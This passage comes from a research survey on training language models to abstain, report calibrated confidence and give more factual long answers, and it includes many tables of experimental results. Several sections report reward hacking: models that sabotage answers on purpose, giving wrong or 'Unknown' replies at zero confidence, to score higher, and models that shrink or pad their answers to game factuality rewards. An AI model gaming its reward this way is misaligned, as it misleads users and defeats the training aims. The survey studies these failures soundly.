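| Mohamadi and colleagues | Penalty of 1, Qwen 4B, competition math | 1.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | Penalty of 10, Qwen 4B, competition math | 25.7 | 8.7 | 0.3 |

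Whether a trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is. If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, every row but the last is an improvement. The last is worthwhile only if an error does at least three times that much harm. Avoiding the first errors loses few correct answers, because the model declines questions it was very likely to get wrong, but each further reduction in errors loses more.

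The rows also show how well each model chose which questions to decline. Llama trained with TruthRL declined about 49% of the questions it was asked to answer from memory and gave 5.7 fewer correct answers per 100 than it did with the binary reward. So it would have correctly answered roughly one in eight of the declined questions if trained with the binary reward. For the plain ternary reward on Natural Questions, the share is about two in five. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess, it correctly answered about a tenth of the questions it normally declined. That share is close to the best result in these rows and is what successful training with a ternary reward would produce, although other training could produce it too.

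## Training experiments that reward calibrated confidence

When a model abstains, it withholds a doubtful answer that might have been right. It could instead give its best answer and state how likely that answer is to be correct. A reader could then rely on an answer given at 95% confidence, check one given at 60% and disregard one given at 10%. Since 2025, several groups have trained open models to do this by rewarding confidence that matches accuracy. The trained models state much more realistic percentages, but they make about as many errors as before, and their confidence is less reliable on subjects unlike those in the training questions.

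### A reward for correct answers and honest confidence

A scoring rule grades a stated probability against what happened. The rule is proper if forecasters get the best average score by stating the probability they believe.

Some scoring rules look sensible but are not proper. Suppose the penalty is the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Someone with a 70% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%, so this rule encourages exaggeration. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for forecasts in 1950, squares the gap. The average penalty is then 0.21 for saying 70%, the lowest possible, and 0.30 for saying 100%.

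The Brier score alone is a bad reward for a model that also chooses its answers, because a model that is sure to be wrong can say so and pay nothing. When Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model on the Brier score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. Their main method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), therefore adds the usual point for a correct answer:

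reward = correct − (*q* − correct)²

Here *q* is the stated confidence, and "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the model has probability *p* of being right, then

expected reward = *p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last form shows both incentives. Any gap between *q* and *p* lowers the reward, so the best confidence to state is *p*. A model that states *p* earns *p*², which rises with *p*, so choosing the answer most likely to be right still increases the reward. The table shows the calculation for a model with a 30% chance of being right.

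| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward at *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | −0.40 |

The top and bottom rows match a ternary reward of 1, 0 and −1, with zero confidence in place of an abstention. RLCR also assigns rewards to the confidence levels in between.

The RLCR reward also equals the threshold rule averaged over all thresholds. Suppose a tester draws a threshold *t* at random between 0 and 1 and treats the model as abstaining, for zero points, if its confidence *q* is below *t*. Otherwise, a right answer earns 2(1 − *t*) points and a wrong one loses 2*t*. The average score is then 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, the same as in RLCR. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan,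 Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that every reward of this type that encourages both honesty and effort is a weighted average over thresholds, plus an optional fixed bonus for being right. A model that learns to state its confidence is therefore learning to handle every threshold at once. Wu and colleagues had tried to teach this by naming a different threshold in each question, but found that too noisy.

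### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with supporting paragraphs. To vary the model's uncertainty, they removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed for the answer. The model reasoned, answered, wrote a short analysis of what might be wrong and then stated its confidence. They used GRPO but did not divide by the standard deviation, a step that had caused problems in the abstention experiments.

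They report two measures of confidence, calibration error and AUROC. To calculate calibration error, they group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 60 are right, the gap for that group is 30 points. AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

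Each cell in the table gives the result on HotpotQA and then the average over six tests that were not part of training.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7; 53.3 | 53; 40 | 0.54; 0.54 |
| Binary reward | 63.0; 53.9 | 37; 46 | 0.50; 0.50 |
| Binary reward, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0; 53.9 | 7; 24 | 0.66; 0.58 |
| Reward for abstaining | 62.1; 54 | 31; 35 | 0.61; 0.59 |
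| RLCR | 62.1; 56.2 | 3; 21 | 0.69; 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Most of the improvement came from the new reward. Asking the model trained with a binary reward to analyze its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 37 to 34 points, while the RLCR model's error was 9 points even without the analysis. The comparison with abstention training is somewhat unfair because that model had never been trained to state a confidence.

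The RLCR model still got about 38% of the questions wrong, slightly more than the model trained with a binary reward. One SimpleQA question asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer was Annick Bricaud. The model trained with a binary reward named the wrong person with 100% confidence. The RLCR model also gave a wrong name, but with 25% confidence and a note that the name was not well known in oceanography.

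The average for the six other tests hides large differences:

| Test | RLCR accuracy (%) | Calibration error, binary reward (points) | Calibration error, RLCR (points) | AUROC, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.8 | 38 | 6 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | 12.1 | 88 | 34 | 0.60 |
| GPQA (science) | 41.5 | 60 | 16 | 0.55 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3 | 9 | 30 | 0.73 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4 | 61 | 19 | 0.72 |
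| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 86.3 | 20 | 20 | 0.74 |

If nearly all the miscalibration on each test was in one direction, these figures imply an average stated confidence of about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy on the two tests differed by 79 points, so the model adjusted its confidence far too little, leaving it overconfident about obscure facts and underconfident about common sense. Its accuracy on TriviaQA happened to be close to the 62% it had on HotpotQA, which may be part of why it looked well calibrated there.

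Calibration was worse when the training subject was more distant from the test questions. After RLCR training on math problems, calibration error was 10 points on math, compared with 26 for a binary reward, but 54 points on SimpleQA. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration outside the training domain is often still poor. They also found that on unfamiliar subjects, the model could give contradictory answers to the same question with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

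### Why a logarithmic score behaves differently

The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule. When a model states confidence *q*, it receives log *q* for a right answer and log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, so its reward is at most zero. This rule penalizes confident wrong answers much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a model says 99% instead of 90% and is wrong, its Brier penalty rises from 0.81 to 0.98, while its logarithmic penalty doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. The logarithmic penalty grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

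Adding a logarithmic score to a one-point reward for correctness is therefore risky, because a model can sometimes score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. A model that has a 30% chance of being right and reports that confidence would average −0.31, but it could earn 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The deliberately wrong answer earns more whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues prove that, to prevent this, the reward for a correct answer must be at least as large as the greatest amount by which the penalty for a right answer can exceed the penalty for a wrong one at the same confidence. For the Brier score that amount is 1, so RLCR just meets the condition. The logarithmic score has no upper limit on that amount, so no finite reward is large enough.

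Damani and colleagues trained models on a guessing game designed to leave them very uncertain. The model trained with the logarithmic reward gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, while the one trained with the Brier reward got 34% right. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic reward did not cause this collapse and lowered accuracy only from 62.1% to 59.5%.

Tan and colleagues then found the sabotage in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on ordinary datasets. The table shows percent accuracy on HotpotQA questions, sorted by difficulty, with some paragraphs removed, and on the easy part of DeepMath, a set of math problems.

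| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 |
| RLCR | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 |
| RLCR with the Brier penalty doubled | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness plus a weaker logarithmic score | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 53.3 |

If the Brier penalty is doubled, a model with less than a 50% chance of being right earns more reward by deliberately answering wrong with a confidence of 0. As expected, the model lost a larger share of its correct answers on the harder questions, and some of its responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Multiplying the logarithmic score by about 0.19 removed the problem, because answering wrong on purpose then earns more reward only when the chance of being right is below about 1.3%.

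The logarithmic score is harmless if a model cannot influence whether it is right. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several rewards on 965 forecasting questions, where the task is to estimate a probability. The model trained on the logarithmic score had the lowest calibration error, and the one trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score.

### Rewarding the confidence separately

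*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025) trains a model with a logarithmic reward. The model answers a question, then states its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. Training adjusts only the stated confidence, so the model cannot learn to increase its reward by sabotaging the answer. The method also limits how extreme the confidence can be, which keeps the penalty finite.

Training Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA with a reward for calibrated confidence reduced calibration error from 35 to 2 points and raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. A small classifier that used the model's internal activity had a similar calibration error but a lower AUROC, 0.82. The method also worked on Qwen and Gemma models, although their calibration error remained between 9 and 15 points.

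Transfer to other subjects was again uneven. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, calibration error fell from 45 to 11 points. On CommonsenseQA, it stayed at about 29 points, although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. The model had become somewhat better at giving its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, but its confidence levels overall were no closer to its actual accuracy.

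Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, give a further reason for separating the two rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on a math competition from about 88% to over 98%. They prove that in an overconfident model whose confidence is higher on right answers, a change that improves accuracy tends to raise confidence too, which worsens calibration. This is compatible with the RLCR proof that a perfectly trained model need not sacrifice accuracy, because the conflict they describe can arise before training reaches that point.

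DCPO rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. It scores the confidence partly against the share of correct responses in the GRPO group, which is a less noisy signal than the correctness of a single response. On five math tests, DCPO reduced Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 44 to 13 points, and accuracy was 4.3% higher than with RLCR.

Another group did not find that advantage in accuracy when it compared the two methods. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with each method and measured math accuracy of 64.7% for DCPO and 65.3% for RLCR. A binary reward gave 64.2%, so neither method seems to have reduced accuracy. DCPO had slightly lower calibration error than RLCR on math and slightly higher error on general questions.

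### Models that start out too confident

Wang and colleagues trace much of the remaining error to how the model behaves before reinforcement learning. They sampled responses from three open models and found that fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 50%, even though many of the answers were wrong. A model that almost never states 20% confidence has almost no chance to learn through reinforcement learning when 20% would be right, just as Jha and colleagues' Granite model could not learn to abstain on competition math.

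The model's confidence scores were still bunched together after RLCR training. From an easier math test to a harder one, its accuracy fell by 39.1%, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%. During training, calibration error fell but AUROC did not rise, which suggests that the model was shifting its confidence across all answers rather than learning to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

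The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on worked examples first. It samples 50 responses to each question and sets each response's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 are right, the target is 70% for the right responses and 20% for the wrong ones, which averages to the success rate of 40% across all 50. CalibSFT then selects equal numbers of examples for each target so that the model practices the full range. The model learns reasoning only from the correct responses but confidence from all of them.

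The table gives the calibration error and AUROC of five methods with and without this first stage. CoCA and C3RL are two other methods from 2026. The general questions mostly test factual knowledge or reading.

| Method | Calibration error, math (points) | Calibration error, general questions (points) | AUROC, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 14 → 9 | 31 → 18 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 17 → 14 | 24 → 19 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
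| DCPO | 12 → 10 | 32 → 17 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| CoCA | 20 → 19 | 24 → 19 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| C3RL | 28 → 14 | 48 → 17 | 0.62 → 0.63 |

The first stage helped every method without lowering average accuracy, but on general questions it improved calibration much more than discrimination. All the models were still off by 17 to 19 points on those questions. Training used only math, so a broader mix might do better, although Wang and colleagues did not test that.

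### Stated confidence as a way to abstain

A developer can turn stated confidence into abstention by withholding every answer whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared this with training a model directly to abstain, using math problems and Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. At both sizes, direct training gave more right answers and fewer errors than RLCR with a threshold.

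GracefulRL avoids the collapse that affects simpler rewards for abstaining. It maximizes a weighted sum of the log probability of a right answer and the log probability of not making an error, so the incentive to solve problems does not fade when right answers become rare. A single model learned five levels of caution, which the user selects with an instruction such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On AIME, a math competition, the most cautious level reduced the error share from 79.1% under ordinary training to 8.9%, while accuracy fell by only 3.1 points.

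The bunching that Wang and colleagues found may partly explain this, since no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones with the same stated confidence. The result also comes only from math, where a model can detect that its reasoning is going badly. It is an open question whether direct training would beat a threshold on factual recall, where there is often no reasoning to inspect.

### Faithful uncertainty

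In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) propose that a model's wording should match its internal confidence, which they call faithful uncertainty. They define internal confidence by how likely the model is to contradict itself, so "I am confident" should mean that it would probably give the same answer if asked again.

Faithful wording expresses doubt when a model's answers vary, so the chatbot that gave three different titles for Kalai's dissertation should have sounded unsure. But if a model gives the same wrong title every time, faithful wording is confident. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can fix them. RLCR is stricter because it compares confidence with the truth, so it would penalize the repeated error.

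Yona and colleagues argue that the looser aim is easier to achieve because measuring a model's consistency requires nothing outside the model. They did not train a model to test this, but they cite early progress with prompting, worked examples and direct changes to a model's internal activity. As with R-Tuning, worked examples that express doubt go out of date as the model's knowledge changes.

They also see a use for internal confidence in models with search. A model that recognizes its uncertainty can limit its searches to questions it is unsure about. It can also weigh a doubtful web page against what it learned in training. Without that ability, it may search constantly or rely on whatever it finds.

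### How many correct answers abstention costs

The main argument for expressing doubt instead of abstaining is that abstaining discards correct answers. Yona and colleagues estimate that a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to give up 52% of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5%.

The 52% figure comes from a simulation, not a test of a real model. The simulation used confidence scores generated to resemble published results for a well-calibrated model, with an AUROC of 0.71. A rough calculation with the same AUROC also gives a loss of 52%, assuming that the scores of right and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves of equal width and that the 5% refers to all questions. Out of 100 questions, the model would then answer 36 correctly and 5 incorrectly and decline 59, so about one in eight of its answers would still be wrong.

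The loss depends heavily on how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In the simulation, it falls to about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and drops below 5% only at 0.95 or more. Yona and colleagues report that earlier research on factual questions found AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.85, including an average of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. Training can produce somewhat higher values on familiar questions, such as the 0.86 that Rewarding Doubt reached on TriviaQA, but the models that Wang and colleagues tested on unfamiliar questions stayed below 0.75.

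A leading model may lose a smaller share of its correct answers than the 52% estimate. In the *Nature* experiment, the consistency check reduced Gemini 3 Pro's error share from 28% to 9% and its accuracy from 71% to 61%, a loss of about 14% of its correct answers. The same bell-curve calculation with an AUROC of 0.71 would predict a loss of about 38%. The 52% estimate is therefore best read as the loss for a model with mediocre discrimination under a strict target, and it may not apply to every model.

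Yona and colleagues also argue that models have become more factual mostly by storing more facts, not by getting better at identifying which facts they lack. GPT-5-mini is at least a partial exception, since it improved on o4-mini mainly by declining questions it would probably have answered incorrectly.

### Whether the stated confidence means anything

A model might learn to sound uncertain without assessing its own knowledge. Yona and colleagues raise this objection themselves, giving the example of a model that hedges whenever a question mentions something rare. The RLCR results offer some support for the objection, since the model's average confidence changed little between SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA. Its AUROC scores of 0.60 on SimpleQA and 0.55 on GPQA are also not far above chance.

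However, when Damani and colleagues had the RLCR model reconsider the same answer several times, its confidence usually changed little. It varied more when the model worked through the question again from the beginning, as it should if confidence depends on the particular answer and reasoning. They also removed the stated confidence from models' written responses and trained separate classifiers to predict from the remaining text whether the answer was right. Small classifiers did better with responses from the RLCR model than from the one trained with a binary reward, so the written analysis apparently contained useful information. A larger classifier did equally well with both.

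None of this proves that the model is inspecting its own knowledge. It may only have learned to express less confidence about obscure people. That habit would still often help readers, because models are less accurate about them, but it would fail without warning on subjects where rarity is a poor guide to accuracy.

A good average can also hide such failures. Suppose half of a model's questions are about math, where it is right 90% of the time, and half are about history, where it is right 30% of the time. If it always states 60% confidence, its overall calibration error is zero, yet it is 30 points too confident about history. Similarly, the model trained with a binary reward looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because it was 85–100% confident about everything and happened to be right about 91% of the time on that test.

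Separate results for each subject would expose the problem. Yona and colleagues recommend also plotting how many correct answers a model loses at each error rate. The curve shows whether the model's confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones, which calibration error does not measure. It also shows whether a new method is better than setting a stricter threshold on the old model.

### Whether hedged errors still count

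Yona and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for confident errors. This matches the common complaint that chatbots present false statements as fact. But under that definition, a company could report fewer hallucinations from a model that gives just as many wrong answers. SimpleQA counts hedged errors like any others, so RLCR could make a model express much less confidence in its wrong answers without lowering its SimpleQA error share.

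Hedging also helps only if readers pay attention to it. They may skip over "I might be mistaken", especially if it appears in every response, and they may prefer a competitor's model that sounds more certain. Yona and colleagues answer that a model can attach its doubt to a specific date or line of code instead of the whole response, and that creative writing doesn't need these warnings. This is reasonable, but they report no experiment with readers. The experiments with RLCR and Rewarding Doubt measured only whether the models' confidence percentages were accurate. An earlier method, LACIE, trained a model on how a listener interpreted its confidence, but the listener was another language model.

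Software can act on a confidence percentage even if people would ignore it. If confidence is below 50%, an application could hide the answer, search the web or pass the question to a stronger model. Wang and colleagues report that CalibSFT helped with choosing which answers to release and which questions to pass on. These uses also require accurate confidence on the subjects users ask about, where the trained models are weakest.

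## Training experiments that reward accurate long answers

A ternary reward grades a whole response as correct, wrong or an abstention, which doesn't suit a biography with dozens of claims, some true and some false. Since 2025, researchers have trained models with rewards calculated from the individual claims in an answer or in the reasoning before it. In one experiment, the share of claims supported by evidence rose from 45% to 68%, and the answers also contained more supported claims. But models can raise such rewards by writing less or by drifting off the subject. An independent attempt to reproduce five methods found almost no gain.

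### From claims to a reward

Most methods follow the same four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that someone could check. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes" contains two.
2. A program retrieves passages from the web or Wikipedia, and a language model judges whether they support each claim.
3. A formula turns the results into a reward.
4. Reinforcement learning, usually GRPO, makes high-scoring answers more likely.

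Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. VeriScore, a common tool for measuring it, checks claims against web search results. An older tool, FActScore, was designed for biographies. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for reinforcement learning.

In earlier work, *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian et al., 2023) avoided the delay by scoring answers for factuality before training. It used the scores to pair better answers with worse ones, then trained on the pairs with DPO. *FLAME* (2024) reports that this kind of training made models more factual but worse at following instructions.

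### How a shorter answer can score higher

Suppose a user asks about a scientist's life. One answer makes 20 claims, 18 of them true, and another makes five, all true. The longer answer contains more than three times as many true claims, but its precision is lower. The table shows both answers' scores under several formulas, assuming that the checker makes no mistakes.

| Reward | 18 of 20 claims true | 5 of 5 claims true |
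|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1 if nothing is false, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| True claims ÷ (all claims + 1) | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| The same, plus 0.1 × ln(1 + true claims) | 1.15 | 1.01 |
| True claims − 0.5 × all claims | 8 | 2.5 |

Under plain precision, an extra claim raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be true than the average claim already in the answer. The all-or-nothing reward discourages extra claims more strongly, because a single false one loses the entire reward.

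The last formula is based on *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), which gives a point for each true claim and subtracts a fixed penalty for every claim. The penalty of 0.5 is only for illustration. A claim is then worth including if its chance of being true exceeds the penalty, which is the threshold rule applied to one claim at a time. To stop a model from earning points with easy but useless claims, the method gives −1 to any answer that scores too low on relevance, verifiability or faithfulness.

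### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut VeriScore's checking time to under five seconds per answer and used it in this reward:

*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*R*

*F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims. *R* is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance.

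The relevance term was a response to models that changed the subject. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one model answered that he was an immigration attorney and that details about his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own most accurate answers, then used reinforcement learning on 4,000 questions. The table gives averages over six tests. The win rate is how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

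| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

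Rewarding precision and detail without relevance scored best on the factual measures, but GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's answers 63% of the time. Many of the added claims were general truths with little bearing on the question. Adding the relevance term kept most of the gain in precision, and GPT-4o slightly preferred the resulting answers to the untrained model's. DPO reached nearly the same precision, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%, so reinforcement learning's advantage here was mostly in the usefulness of the answers.

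### All-or-nothing rewards

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a simpler rule they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). An answer gets a reward of 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The checker reads the whole answer at once instead of splitting it into claims.

This reward gives no credit for detail, so the protection against very short answers comes from the KL penalty. If the starting model writes long answers, the trained model can earn more reward while staying close to it by dropping doubtful claims and keeping the rest.

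After training, Qwen3-8B made an average of 13.6 claims per biography, down from 30.0, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. False claims therefore fell from about 21 per biography to 5. Across two tests of long answers, the average share of false claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. The model also learned to decline to answer short questions, since "I don't know" contradicts nothing.

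The model's other skills changed little. Its average score on ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following went from 61.6 to 62.2. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges responses to general instructions, its score fell from 54.7 to 53.9, but it fell to 42.2 when the reward was VeriScore. That VeriScore reward apparently lacked the separate relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had found necessary. The researchers stopped training if any of the ten scores fell by more than 10%, which helps explain why so little was lost. In another run, with a KL penalty a third as strong, the model did exploit the reward by writing brief, uninformative answers.

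Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, found a larger loss of detail with a similar reward, which was given only if every sentence was supported. To measure whether an answer covered what the question called for, they had two language models list the points a good answer should include and a third merge the lists into a rubric. Most of the coverage score comes from required points, and optional points count only once the answer covers all the required ones.

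The mixed reward gives 0.5 for a flawless answer, up to 0.4 for coverage, and 0.1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. The last column gives the win rate against a fixed opponent on creative writing, which the training did not target.

| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence (%) | Rubric coverage (%) | Claims per answer | Creative writing (%) |
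|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.4 | 45.9 | 16.0 | 20.8 |
| Flawless answers only | 41.2 | 33.4 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| Coverage only | 9.7 | 54.6 | 36.0 | 37.6 |
| Mixed | 27.3 | 49.9 | 24.9 | 29.2 |

The all-or-nothing reward nearly doubled the share of flawless answers but halved the creative-writing win rate. The mixed reward improved all four measures, though the gain in flawless answers was much smaller.

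It is a little surprising that the mixed reward worked, because a flawed answer can earn at most 0.5 and a flawless one earns at least that. It probably worked because most answers have a flaw anyway. If an answer is unlikely to be flawless, adding another risky claim barely lowers the expected reward and may cover another point.

The model's gains were also largest on tests that supplied documents. Under the mixed reward, the share of flawless biographies it wrote from memory fell from about 10% to zero. Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the model's limited knowledge of the people it wrote about.

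A distilled DeepSeek model's answers shrank sharply within a few steps of all-or-nothing training. As a further safeguard, the researchers began giving a fixed penalty to any answer too short to judge.

### A checklist of what the model already knows

A rubric written by stronger models may require facts that the trained model doesn't have. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, built their checklists from the model's own knowledge instead. They sampled eight answers to each question from the pretrained model, extracted the claims and checked them against Wikipedia. They then removed duplicates and trivia from the supported claims and used the rest as the checklist for that question. They also trained a small scorer on the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a claim is true without looking anything up.

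The main reward combines how much of the checklist the answer covers, its accuracy on the items it addresses, and the scorer's average rating of all its claims. A short or vague answer loses points for missing items, and true claims about another subject don't increase coverage. A small reward for general quality and a penalty for excessive length discourage padding. Since training requires no searches, calculating the reward is about five times faster than with FActScore.

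The table shows how the balance between the checklist and the scorer affected Qwen2.5-14B. Recall on LongWiki, a test based on Wikipedia articles, counts supported claims up to a target of 32 per answer. The win rate is from LongFact, another test of long answers.

| Reward | FActScore precision (%) | LongWiki precision (%) | LongWiki recall (%) | LongFact win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.8 | 43.5 | 66.1 | – |
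| Checklist only | 48.8 | 42.4 | 67.8 | 95.0 |
| Checklist and scorer | 61.2 | 55.2 | 68.1 | 94.6 |
| Scorer only | 69.6 | 72.4 | 36.9 | 36.8 |

Using the scorer alone gave the highest precision but cut recall almost in half. Adding the checklist restored the detail but lowered precision somewhat.

The gain looks smaller when compared with the standard instruction-tuned version of the same model, which already had a FActScore precision of 61.1%, almost exactly what the new method achieved from the pretrained version. Applying the method to the instruction-tuned model raised its precision only to 65.0%. The method increased detail more than precision. On LongFact, recall rose from 41% to 69% and precision from 79% to 81%. The higher recall means that the model expressed more of what it knew. The checklist contains only facts that the pretrained model could already produce, so the method is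 not designed to teach the model new ones.

### Rewarding each step of the reasoning

The rewards described so far apply to the finished answer, but a model can make a false statement earlier, in its chain of thought. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, proposed factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO), which checks each sentence of the reasoning against supplied evidence. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if it does neither, as with "Wait" or "Let me think". The response's reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct.

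FSPO also changes which parts of a response training reinforces. Ordinary GRPO gives every word in a response the same advantage. If a response has an advantage of 1.2 but contains a false sentence, FSPO gives the words in that sentence an advantage of −1.2, so training discourages them even though the response as a whole did well. In a response with an advantage of −0.8, the words in a supported sentence receive 0.8, so training reinforces them.

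Li and Ng used FSPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 questions with Wikipedia passages and 8,000 math problems. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. Accuracy on HaluEval-QA, where the model judges which of two answers is correct, rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. Math scores also improved, as expected after training on math. FSPO did better than GRPO with only the answer reward, and the two methods produced responses of about the same length.

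These results provide little evidence about long answers, because Li and Ng did not report precision or claim counts for them. HaluEval-QA may also measure more than factual judgment. Guessing between two answers should give a score of about 50%, but one distilled reasoning model scored 11.6%, which suggests that some models failed to answer in the expected format.

Later methods build on the same idea. *FARCA* (2026) splits the reasoning into individual facts and weights each fact's score by its reliability. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) criticizes most existing methods for depending on outside knowledge to detect errors, and uses the consistency of reasoning steps instead.

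A model could also keep its doubtful ideas in the reasoning and leave them out of the answer. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to label each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable. They used VeriScore to label the training examples and had GPT-5 rewrite the answers to rely only on the reliable steps. The models learned from these examples, and the smaller ones then learned from a larger trained model, with no factuality reward.

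The method raised Llama-3.1-8B's F1 score from 61.5 to 71.8 and Qwen3-8B's from 65.6 to 70.6. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and recall here stops rising once an answer reaches a target number of supported claims. Answers from the Qwen models became 56–63% shorter, so a reader may lose some detail that F1 does not count. The labels affected what the models wrote. Answers grew longer when the researchers changed unreliable labels to reliable ones, and shorter when they did the reverse.

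### Whether the gains hold up

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt five methods and applied each to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. None substantially improved the model. With the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, precision on biographies fell from 35.1% to 34.2%, and supported claims from 12.0 to 10.1 per answer. This was only a partial test of the original method, because Amatya and colleagues used about a tenth of the published training and updated only a small set of added parameters.

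The method also increased errors on short questions. On SimpleQA, the trained model answered 53% of questions wrongly, up from about 15%, and abstained on 41%, down from 81%. The reward may encourage this, because a refusal contains no supported claims and so gets the same zero for precision as an answer in which every claim is false. However, reinforcement learning changed accuracy on short questions very little after the initial training on worked examples, so the examples may be more responsible for the increase.

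FAITH, another of the five methods, produced a real instance of the made-up example. It rewards short answers to factual questions, and the trained model also gave short answers when asked for biographies, averaging 0.6 claims per answer. It had the highest precision of any model in the comparison.

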